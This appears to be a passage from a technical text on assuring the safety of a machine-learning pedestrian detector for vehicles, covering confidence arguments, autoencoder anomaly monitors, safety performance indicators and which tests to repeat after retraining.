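At a trust of 0.8, testing on ten times as many encounters barely changes the result, because the doubt is about the type of data rather than the amount. An audit that raised trust to 0.95, for example by showing that the test streets resemble those where the vehicle is meant to drive, would help far more.

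The trust value of 0.8 can be criticised as arbitrary. Burton and Herd make this criticism of numerical confidence methods in general, whose inputs are uncertain and subjective. The choice of base rate can distort the result just as much. If the team sets the base rate at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected miss rate at a trust of 0.8 falls from 11.8% to 3.6%. The claim then appears to hold without any new evidence, and a reader who sees only the final percentage would not know why.

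Defenders can reply that a purely verbal argument relies on the same judgements, and that the calculation at least makes them visible. A reviewer can lower the trust value and see that the expected miss rate reaches 5% at about 0.94. This is a good use of the method, but nobody can reliably tell a trust of 0.93 from one of 0.95. The team can therefore use the calculation to decide which doubt to investigate next, but should not base a release on it. Burton and Herd themselves conclude that a robust argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as quantitative evidence.

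### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

After release, the car will encounter inputs that the test set did not cover, and a monitor can check for some of them. SMIRK's anomaly detector is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It was trained on the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds a fixed threshold.

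The monitor's input greatly affects how well it works. When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole image, it responded to large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but not to a single strange object. It worked better when given only the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. It was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. A simpler tool, such as a rain sensor or a map of the permitted streets, may be enough to detect when the vehicle leaves the operational design domain (ODD).

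Testers score a monitor by two rates, the share of unfamiliar inputs it rejects and the share of familiar ones it rejects by mistake. SMIRK's monitor removed all 456 false positives on cubes and pyramids, but also 1.4% of correct pedestrian detections. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the *area under the ROC curve*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

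A monitor with a good test score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly rejects 2% of familiar ones, and one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 frames, it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. At ten frames per second, that is a false alarm about every five seconds, so the car cannot stop for each one. It might respond only when alarms persist, but this would delay its response.

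A monitor's alarms may not match the detector's errors. The monitor may flag a pedestrian in an unusual coat whom the detector found, but fail to flag an ordinary-looking one whom the detector missed. The team should also measure what share of the missed pedestrians appear in flagged frames. SMIRK's monitor cannot flag missed pedestrians, because it examines only the boxes that the detector returns.

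The response to an alarm also matters. When SMIRK rejects an object, it leaves the decision to brake to the driver. A driverless car would need a different response, such as slowing down until a second sensor has checked the object.

### Indicators that reopen a claim

A monitor responds within seconds, whereas a safety performance indicator (SPI) is measured over weeks and can provide evidence that a claim in the safety case is wrong. For goal 2 in the branch above, the team could record every pedestrian in fog whom the lidar tracked in time for the car to stop, and calculate the percentage that the camera network missed. The threshold would be 5%, as in the goal.

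Suppose the cars record 200 such encounters in a month and the camera misses 18 people, or 9%. If the true miss rate were 5%, 18 or more misses would occur only about 1% of the time. The team should reopen goal 2 and everything that depends on it, including goal 1 and the claim about the camera and lidar together. The test set may have been unrepresentative, or something may have changed since the test, such as the camera's position after a repair. Until the team finds the cause, it could remove fog from the ODD.

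With monthly checks at this level, a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would have about a one in seven chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is probably acceptable, since a false alarm leads only to an investigation. The more serious weakness is that the indicator leaves out anyone the lidar also missed. Finding those people requires some independent review of recordings.

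Paterson and colleagues distinguish between online monitoring, which checks whether the component still meets its requirements, and offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements themselves are still suitable. In their example, users of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer discovered during deployment that it could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard that the original analysis had missed. Similarly, a pedestrian detector could stay below its permitted miss rate while people begin to use the streets in ways that the hazard analysis did not consider.

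### What to test again after retraining

When developers retrain the network, its old test results no longer describe the network in the car. The AMLAS deployment stage covers every update as well as the first release. Which tests developers need to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network, same ODD | All tests of the network in every situation, choice of cut-off, tests of the monitor, joint test with the lidar, driving tests |
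| Same network on a new processor | The frozen test set on that processor, timing, driving tests |
| New camera or mounting position | New recordings, then everything in the first row |
| Larger ODD | Hazard analysis, requirements and test-set design, then everything in the first row |

The second row is necessary even if the training has not changed. To fit a network onto a car's computer, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, which can change its output. Paterson and colleagues therefore rerun the verification on the hardware the vehicle will use.

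The monitor belongs in the first row because its inputs depend on the detector. If the retrained network draws its boxes differently, an autoencoder like SMIRK's receives different inputs, and its old threshold may reject too many people or too few.

The overall miss rate is not enough to compare the two versions. Suppose the old network missed 40 of 1,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 35. If only 15 pedestrians are missed by both, the update has fixed 25 misses and introduced 20 new ones. Chance could easily produce the net gain of five. The team should look at the 20 new misses individually, since they might all involve wheelchair users.

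Repairing a problem can also invalidate the test that revealed it. If SMIRK's developers added the construction worker to the training data, the system would probably stop rejecting him, but they could no longer use him to test how it treats unfamiliar clothing. They would need a new figure, and they have already used all eight in the simulator's catalogue. Road incidents that lead to a repair, as with Waymo's cars and school buses, similarly lose much of their value as tests.
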